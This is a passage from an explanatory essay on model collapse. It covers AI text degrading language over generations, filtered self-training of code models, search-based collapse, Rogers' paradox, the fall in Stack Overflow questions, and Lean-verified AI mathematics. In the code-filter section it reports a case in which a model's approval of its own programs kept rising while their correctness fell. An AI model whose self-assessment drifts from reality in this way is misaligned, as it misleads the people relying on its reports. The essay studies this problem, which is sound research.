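|---|---|---|
| Rare constructions go first, along the same curve as in human language | The rarest quarter kept 32% of its diversity and the most common quarter 88% | The order, but not the curve |
| Grammar becomes more regular | Share of regular English verb forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87 | Yes, if models favour simple forms |
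| Constructions that depend on context go before purely grammatical ones | They lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 | Not this particular order |
| Systematicity rises, then falls | From 0.41 to 0.47 in generation 3, then to 0.31 | No |
| Word frequencies narrow | The exponent that describes them fell from 1.07 to 0.82 | Yes |

Some of the changes look much like those humans make. The models had replaced "wrung" with "wringed" by the third generation, but they still mostly kept the much more common "went" in the tenth. Guo and colleagues report that all five predictions held in both models.

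The evidence is stronger for some predictions than for others. Context-dependent constructions, such as rhetorical questions, may have disappeared first just because they are rare, since the paper also reports a correlation of 0.73 between how common a construction is and how long it survived. The last measure is puzzling because a lower exponent means that word frequencies fall more slowly from common to rare words, which isn't an obvious sign of narrowing.

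The rise and fall of systematicity is the best evidence for the theory. To check that the rise did not come from the models cleaning up messy web text, the researchers repeated the test with artificial text that was already perfectly regular. Systematicity still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33. The fall is clear, but the argument depends on the rise, which is small for an experiment with five runs.

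### Selection by an outside judge

Guo and colleagues also tried two filters. A random filter kept 70% of the passages in each generation. A quality filter kept the 70% that scored highest with a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B. The scores were based on whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether the passage contradicted itself, and whether a summary of it kept its meaning. After ten generations, systematicity was 0.48 with the quality filter and 0.33 with the random filter, which was about the same as with no filter.

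In terms of the Price equation, the quality filter adds selection to a process that otherwise consists only of changes in copying. The researchers interpret the filter as a substitute for the pressure to communicate. This is reasonable, but the result would also fit a simpler explanation, that a larger model removes the smaller one's worst text. The filter slowed other changes but did not stop them, and the share of regular verb forms still rose to 0.71.

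How much a filter helps depends on how well it tells good output from bad. Suppose 30% of the programs a model writes are correct. If a set of tests accepts every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones, about 90% of the accepted programs will be correct. A check that only tests whether a program compiles (can be translated into a form the computer can run) might accept every correct program and 80% of the wrong ones, in which case only about 35% of the accepted programs will be correct. If the model checks its own programs and approves correct and wrong ones at the same rate, the share stays at 30%.

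*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) proves this last point in general form and compares several filters on four code-writing models. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model on the selection. One filter accepted only programs that compiled. Another used fixed rules about length and repetition. Two others relied on the model itself. One of these kept the quarter of programs that were most predictable to the model, and the other kept the quarter that the model rated most clearly as "good" rather than "bad".

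The table shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt in HumanEval+, a standard programming test. For each model, it includes the fixed check and the form of self-scoring that had the better final result on that test.

| Model | Before | No filter | Best fixed check | Best self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
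| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended far below where it started, regardless of the filter. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind requires outside verification, but self-scoring gave the best final result for three of the four models. On a second test, MBPP+, two models did best with no filter. The paper describes a case in which the model's approval of its own programs kept rising while their correctness fell, so the danger that the theorem describes is real, but self-scoring was not worse than the fixed checks overall.

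The comparison was uneven in two ways. First, self-scoring was much more selective. It chose the best 5,000 of 20,000 programs, while the compile check accepted 5,000 of 5,568 in the final round for Qwen. Second, the fixed checks were weak because none tested whether a program did what the task required. In that final round, the compile check raised the share of selected programs that passed the researchers' execution check from 33% to 90%, but the resulting model solved only about a quarter as many problems as it had at the start.

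A fairer test of verification would run each program against test cases, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1, and would keep human-written code in the training data. Guo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Feng and colleagues indicating that whether filtered synthetic data helps depends sharply on the quality of the verifier. According to a proof by Song and colleagues, a model can be the verifier if its judgements stay close to those of a reliable outside check.

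### Collapse without retraining

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so AI text can influence them without entering their training data. Druck and Smith simulated this with commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A model used a set of web pages to answer the same question ten times. The researchers then had it turn one or more of its answers into articles, added the articles to the set, and asked the question again.

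In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. In one simulation, the model was asked for the best streamers on the video platform Twitch, and one page was replaced per round. At first, some names appeared in every answer and others in only two out of ten. After five rounds, each name appeared either always or never. Nine repetitions of this simulation ended with different sets of names, as expected from drift. But the models also cited their own articles more often than other pages of similar quality, so a bias was speeding up the process.

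The simulations leave out people, who would keep publishing new pages, and two of the three designs guarantee that the model sees its own articles. The questions also had no single right answer, whereas ten identical answers to a factual question would be a good result. Still, this form of collapse can happen without a training run and could affect a narrow subject that few people write about.

### AI text in real training data

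The share of AI text on the web is only a rough guide to its share in training data, because developers filter, weight and supplement what they collect. Druck and Smith, of the company Graphite, cite the company's own estimate that AI now produces as many newly published articles as people do. That estimate covers only new articles, while a training set may also contain decades of older text, books and code, and a developer may discard many of the new articles as low quality.

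The share of synthetic data can be very high in later stages of training. Gilestro cites documented cases in which over 98% of the data for alignment, the stage that shapes how a model responds to users, was synthetic. This alone need not cause collapse, which can occur when each generation of models learns only from the output of the last. Developers choose synthetic alignment data deliberately, often from a stronger model, and use it to train a model that has already learned from a large amount of human text.

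We cannot tell from the experiments described here whether a deployed model has collapsed. Shumailov and colleagues and Gerstgrasser and colleagues used language models with at most 125 million weights, and Guo and colleagues and Song and colleagues used models with up to about 7 billion. All four groups built the loop themselves. Druck and Smith used commercial models, but their loop was also artificial.

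Rising scores on general tests would not rule out collapse, because a model can get better at common tasks while forgetting rare ones. A developer could check for collapse by training two otherwise identical models, one on recent web text and one on the same text with suspected AI writing replaced by an equal amount of human writing. The comparison would have to focus on rare facts, minority dialects and unusual constructions. It would have to measure how accurately each model uses them as well as how often, because, as Zhang and colleagues found with bags, a category can stay as common while losing its typical members.

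## Whether model collapse is Rogers' problem again

Model collapse is a different problem from Rogers' paradox, because models can collapse in a world that never changes, and Rogers' result holds even if every copy is perfect. But both problems get worse when fewer people find things out for themselves and write down what they found, and people have less reason to do that once they can ask a model.

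In a recent preprint, *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Nam Le of the University of Vermont separates model collapse from Rogers' problem and tests each on small language models. The results still need independent replication.

### Two ways for a copy to go wrong

If someone copying a bread recipe leaves out the last line, every later copy will lack it. Le calls this lossy transmission, and uses "staleness" for the failure Rogers studied, in which an accurate copy no longer fits the world.

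One equation covers both:

q in the next generation = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × q now

Here q is the share of facts that a model gets right, φ is the share that fresh human text supplies, σ is the chance that a fact survives copying, and u is the chance that a fact changes between generations.

Suppose fresh text supplies 20% of the facts. If the world never changes and a copied fact has a 90% chance of surviving, the model ends up with 71% of the facts. If copying is perfect but 10% of the facts change each generation, it also ends up with 71%. The model has lost the other 29% in the first case, while in the second it still has answers for them that are out of date.

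Accuracy alone therefore can't show which problem a model has. Le's first version used a single rate for both problems and seemed to fit the results well. A reviewer pointed out that in a fixed world this rate measured sampling loss, not change, and Le now attributes the good fit to errors that cancelled out.

| | Rogers' model | Model collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Does the world change? | Yes, and the paradox depends on it | It need not |
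| Is copying exact? | It can be | No, each model learns imperfectly from a sample |
| What goes wrong? | Copied knowledge becomes false | Rare items disappear and errors build up |
| Do copiers return to learning when copying pays badly? | Yes, because learners then do better | Only if a developer or the people who write decide to change something |
| Who bears the cost of learning? | The learner, who also gets the benefit | The people who supply fresh data, though others get much of the benefit |

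The outcomes also differ, because people at Rogers' equilibrium do as well as they would without copying, whereas a collapsing model gets worse than the models before it. The closest match to collapse in Rogers' model is the case in which everyone copies and nobody learns for themselves.

Even then, Rogers' population can recover more easily than a chain of models. One baker who starts experimenting again can find the right resting time, because there is still dough to test. If the models lose a dialect, the developer can't recover it by experiment and needs speakers or an archive. In simulations by Gilestro, a population that adopted its own collapsed output as its standard for real data never recovered the lost items.

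### Collapse in a fixed world

Le first trained chains of models on books that stayed the same throughout. The simplest type of model predicted each word mainly from the two before it. The first model in each of these chains learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each later model learned from the same amount of text, some of it written by the previous model and the rest taken fresh from the book. Le also trained chains of OPT-125m, the small model that Shumailov and colleagues had used, on Wikipedia text.

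The table shows how many of the original rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) were still in the training text at the end. The word models ran for 12 generations and OPT-125m for ten, with five runs of each.

| Fresh human text in each generation | Word model, Darwin | Word model, Melville | OPT-125m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 18% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 47% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 73% | 81% |
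| 50% | 86% | 87% | 89% |

For the word models, Le could predict these losses without fitting anything to the results. The calculation treats each generation as the fresh sentences plus a random draw of words from the previous text, like the die rolls in the earlier example. Its predictions were all within 3 percentage points of the results. Rogers' mechanism played no part, because Darwin's book was as true in the last generation as in the first.

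The same calculation predicted that OPT-125m would keep only 33% of its rare words without fresh text. It kept 59%, probably because every generation started again from the original pre-trained weights, which already contained many of those words. The model still got much worse at predicting human text, with its perplexity rising from 47 to 102.

This experiment also shows that models can collapse without a built-in preference for typical text, a point that Shumailov and colleagues' work had left open. Le used no beam search and drew each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Adding a preference for typical text made the collapse worse. When Le kept only the half of the passages that were most likely under OPT-125m, 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half.

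A small model that wrote letter by letter instead lost words because it misspelled most rare ones the first time it copied them. After six generations, it retained 4% without fresh text and 41% with 30% fresh text.

### Copies of a world that has moved on

Le then let the world change, at first only in what people write about, by taking the source text from a window of 3,000 sentences that slid through the two books. When 30% of the word models' training text was fresh and the window stood still, the training text contained 81% as many of the current rare words as entirely fresh text would have. This fell to 70% when the window moved to an entirely different set of sentences every generation. The random-draw calculation predicted these figures to within 1 point. The models lacked new words, but this kind of change did not make anything they had copied false.

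OPT-125m gave a similar result on 20,700 abstracts of computational linguistics papers from January 2023 to October 2026, all written after its pre-training. Chains with 30% fresh text gave rare words about 60% as much probability as chains with entirely fresh text. The result was nearly the same whether the abstracts came from one fixed period or moved forward by several months per generation.

To make old text false, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and generated sentences about where they lived. Between generations, each person moved with a set probability. In "restart" chains, each generation of OPT-125m began from the original pre-trained weights. In "inherit" chains, it began from the previous generation's weights, much as a person keeps their memories. These are the results with 30% fresh text:

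| People who move in each generation | Restart: correct / outdated answers | Inherit: correct / outdated answers | Fresh text only: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% / 0% | 65% / 0% | 55% |
| 10% | 18% / 3% | 50% / 8% | 53% |
| 40% | 12% / 8% | 28% / 21% | 53% |

Memory helped most when nobody moved, because each generation added new facts to the ones it already had. When 40% of people moved, the models with inherited weights still gave more correct answers than the models that restarted, but also far more outdated ones.

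Le measured σ and φ in the restart chains where nobody moved, then used the equation to predict the results when people did move. The average errors were at most 2.5 percentage points for people mentioned rarely or moderately often in the text. The method failed for the 200 most-mentioned people, with errors sometimes as large as 70 points, and it described the inherit chains poorly.

Le calls this "Rogers' paradox at the level of the model", which claims too much. The paradox requires that copied facts go out of date and that people choose between learning and copying according to which benefits them more. The experiment shows only the first, because Le fixed the share of fresh text in advance and no model could react to its own mistakes.

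### What brings copiers back to learning

Rogers' population corrects itself because learners do better than copiers once copying becomes too common. A chain of models has no such selection against copying, so each generation trains on the previous one's output however bad it is.

Le adds the payoffs in a mathematical model. A correct answer is worth 1. People can find it themselves, which reduces their payoff by c, or ask an AI for nothing. The next AI then learns from what everybody has written, including what people merely repeated. As in Rogers' model, people switch to whatever pays better until asking and finding out pay the same, which happens when the AI is right with probability 1 − c. If copying is perfect, the share of the training text that must come from people who found out for themselves is then

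fresh share = u × (1 − c) / (c × (1 − u))

When c is 0.3 and 5% of facts change each generation, the AI is right 70% of the time and the fresh share is 12%. Everyone averages 0.7, the same as they would without an AI.

The model also has such an equilibrium in a fixed world, where the fresh share is 19% if each copied fact has a 10% chance of getting lost. So the self-correction Rogers described could also limit collapse, provided people notice when an AI gets worse and respond by finding things out and publishing them.

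Text that the AI puts directly into the training data makes this harder. In the example with 5% change, 12% of people must find things out if people write all the text, and 31% must if the AI writes 60% of it. An AI that always gives the majority answer also needs more fresh text, 32% instead of 12%.

The result that nobody gains depends on everybody having the same c. When Le spread c evenly across people between 0 and 0.6, and the AI wrote 30% of the text, the average payoff rose from 0.70 without the AI to 0.84 with it. The people who found learning hardest gained most. Le derived and simulated these results but did not test them with real users.

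Le also cites a 2026 model by Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin in which people choose between making an effort and using a generative model that becomes less useful as more people rely on it. In their model, welfare can fall below its pre-AI level, which is worse than Rogers' result. Le's equations suggest one way this could happen. If a public forum had kept c at 0.3 and its closure raised c to 0.4, the average payoff at equilibrium would fall from 0.7 to 0.6, and so would the AI's accuracy.

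AI developers do get some feedback. They test models before release, and customers can leave if the answers get worse, so a company would be unlikely to sell the tenth generation of a collapsing chain. But few customers will notice that a model has lost a rare dialect. A developer also suffers only part of the harm from the text its model adds to the web, because its competitors train on the same web.

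The feedback on people who publish is weaker still. A baker who learns how long to rest her dough makes better bread, and her neighbours can copy her even if she doesn't mean to teach them. A programmer who fixes a fault also benefits at once, but others learn the fix only if she writes it up, which takes extra time and may bring her only thanks or a better reputation. If chatbots start giving bad answers, programmers will therefore have a good reason to experiment again, but not necessarily to publish what they find.

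### The fall in questions on Stack Overflow

The best evidence on this comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers ask and answer questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares its weekly posts with those on four similar sites before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Two of the sites were for programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available. The other two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then.

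Six months after the release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites, and the average fall over the six months was 15%. The researchers consider 25% a lower bound, since some people on the other sites probably used ChatGPT too. Weekly posts had already dropped from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. They then fell by another 20,000 in half a year, which would have taken nearly three years at the earlier rate.

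PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online marketing, has since tracked the number of new questions using the site's own database. People asked 1,336,266 in 2022, 398,648 in 2024 and 108,981 in 2025. In July 2026 they asked 1,442, compared with 207,204 in the busiest month, March 2014. The database leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably steeper.

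We can't attribute all of this to AI, because many users had long complained of hostile moderation, and the comparison sites are much less useful for later years, when models had become good at mathematics. But people weren't leaving all online forums. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), Burtch and colleagues found that ChatGPT reduced questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site.

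### What people no longer ask

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell by similar amounts among beginners and experts in the first six months after ChatGPT's release, with no significant change in how readers rated the posts. This suggests that the missing questions were not mostly repeats, whose loss would have removed little knowledge from the forum. The decline was larger for widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had more training text.

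Over a longer period, the mix of questions did change. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI system classify 54,600 questions, mostly to see how difficult questions about Python had become. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions had fallen from about 33% to 7%, while the share of advanced questions had risen from 15% to 54%. Topics with little earlier material also gained share. For instance, questions tagged as being about OpenAI's programming interface grew from 0.008% to 0.150% of the total.

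This looks like the feedback in Rogers' model, since people still ask one another for help where an AI model is likely to fail. The result does not contradict the earlier finding that experts also posted less, because experts can ask basic questions too.

But Han, Kim and colleagues measured the share of questions that were advanced, which rose while the total number of questions fell sharply. If their figures held for the whole site, people asked roughly 17,000 advanced questions in an average month of 2022 and 1,800 in December 2025, a fall of almost 90%.

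Gilestro's rule for fresh data depends on the absolute amount rather than the proportion. Gilestro cites work in which about 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models of very different sizes, so a few hundred good discussions of a new tool might be enough to teach future models about it. But with 1,442 questions a month across all of programming, most new tools will get far fewer.

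Despite these figures, programmers may still be learning for themselves. They may run tests, read error messages and find solutions, but in private conversations with a chatbot. *Coding Alone?* reports that on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, how much a person produces has become less closely linked to how much they take part in public reviews and comments. These changes suggest that people are publishing less, which is a different loss from the one in Rogers' model, where a learner's knowledge is always visible to others.

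Models can still learn from private conversations. If a user tries a suggested fix and reports that it failed, the company gets new evidence from the world. But as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, that evidence belongs to the company. Competitors, researchers and other programmers can't read it, and the company with the most users gets the most of it.

AI companies can also pay for human text. OpenAI partnered with Stack Overflow in 2024. PPC Land reports that Reddit earned $36 million from licensing its data in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising. These payments go to the platforms, so they encourage people to write only if the platforms share some of the benefit with contributors. The number of new questions on Stack Overflow kept falling after the agreement.

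### Mathematics as a source of new knowledge

AI systems can also be learners, adding knowledge if something other than human text corrects them, as the rules do in Go and test cases do in programming. Collins and colleagues list running code, searching the web and taking physical action as ways an AI might learn by acting. Searching the web hardly belongs on that list, since it mostly returns what people or other models have written. Physical experiments are a valid example, though they use materials and can't run faster than the process being studied.

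Mathematics has a particularly strong check. Lean is a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. In August 2026, OpenAI used it to check ten results from its model Astra on problems that had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that the files contained no "sorry", which marks an unproved step in Lean. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI writes that the AI system produced the arguments and that OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

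On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the chatbot. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* adds that nearly all of them came from a single AI agent given a single prompt.

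These manuscripts don't all have the same standing:

| | With a complete Lean proof | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| What supports the result | A computer has checked every step | The model's written argument, and any review by mathematicians |
| What could still be wrong | The formal statement may not match the theorem as mathematicians understand it | Any step of the argument |
| Who has to check it | Mathematicians compare the statement with the claim | Specialists check the whole proof |

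Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI has formalised many of the proofs and plans to add more. The company acknowledges that some of the others may contain errors, so the figure of 722 is a count of manuscripts rather than established theorems.

The collection includes claimed proofs of famous conjectures, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that mathematicians have not confirmed these claims and that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results.

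The proofs that pass the check are good evidence that an AI system can do more than copy. Its methods may come from human papers, but a correct proof of an open problem is new knowledge. It is less clear what corrected the model while it worked. Lean may have rejected its failed attempts, in which case the model learned somewhat as a Go-playing program does. Or OpenAI may have formalised the arguments only afterwards.

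The release also changes who has to check whether the result is true. A model can produce a manuscript in a few hours, while a specialist may need months to review it. OpenAI leaves much of that work to other people if it publishes without a Lean proof, but takes on most of it if it formalises the proof first.

All 722 manuscripts are AI-written text that later models may also learn from. The verified ones can add knowledge even though no person wrote the argument, while an unverified one may pass on a mistake. In Le's model, with c at 0.3, checking is worthwhile only if it lowers the checker's payoff by less than 0.21. If it lowers it by 0.05, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93. Once somebody has written a proof in Lean, checking it again takes very little effort.

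Even a perfect supply of proofs would deal with only part of the problem. Theorems stay true when the world changes, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that AI systems will keep up with facts that change. Proofs also cannot replace the rare words, minority dialects or unusual ways of writing that a model has lost, so the developer needs samples of what people say and write.

### Subjects without a quick check

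Formal proof is unusual even within mathematics. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI describes its attempts at ten research-level problems and says that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is interesting or whether its author has properly credited earlier work.

Code is almost as easy to check as mathematics because a computer can run it. Running it also helps catch outdated information, since a program that relies on an outdated tool will often fail. But tests cover only what their writers thought to check, so a program can pass all of them and still be insecure, hard to maintain or useless to the person who asked for it.

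In medicine, farming and education, ideas can be tested against real outcomes, but those outcomes may take years to appear and depend on many other causes. A model can generate a thousand possible treatments in an afternoon, but a trial of just one requires patients, doctors and time. AI systems may help design such studies, but people still have to run them.

Other subjects depend on facts that no calculation can supply, such as who lives in a particular city, what a shop charges or what happened at yesterday's council meeting. Le's invented people are a simple example. Anyone can check where a person lives by asking them, but somebody has to ask again whenever the answer may have changed. Le predicts that models will decline first in subjects like these, where facts change quickly and much of the available text is copied.

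People don't agree on what a correct answer would be in ethics, literary criticism and much personal advice. Developers can train a model on ratings of its answers, but those ratings reflect the raters' opinions, so the model is still learning from other people.
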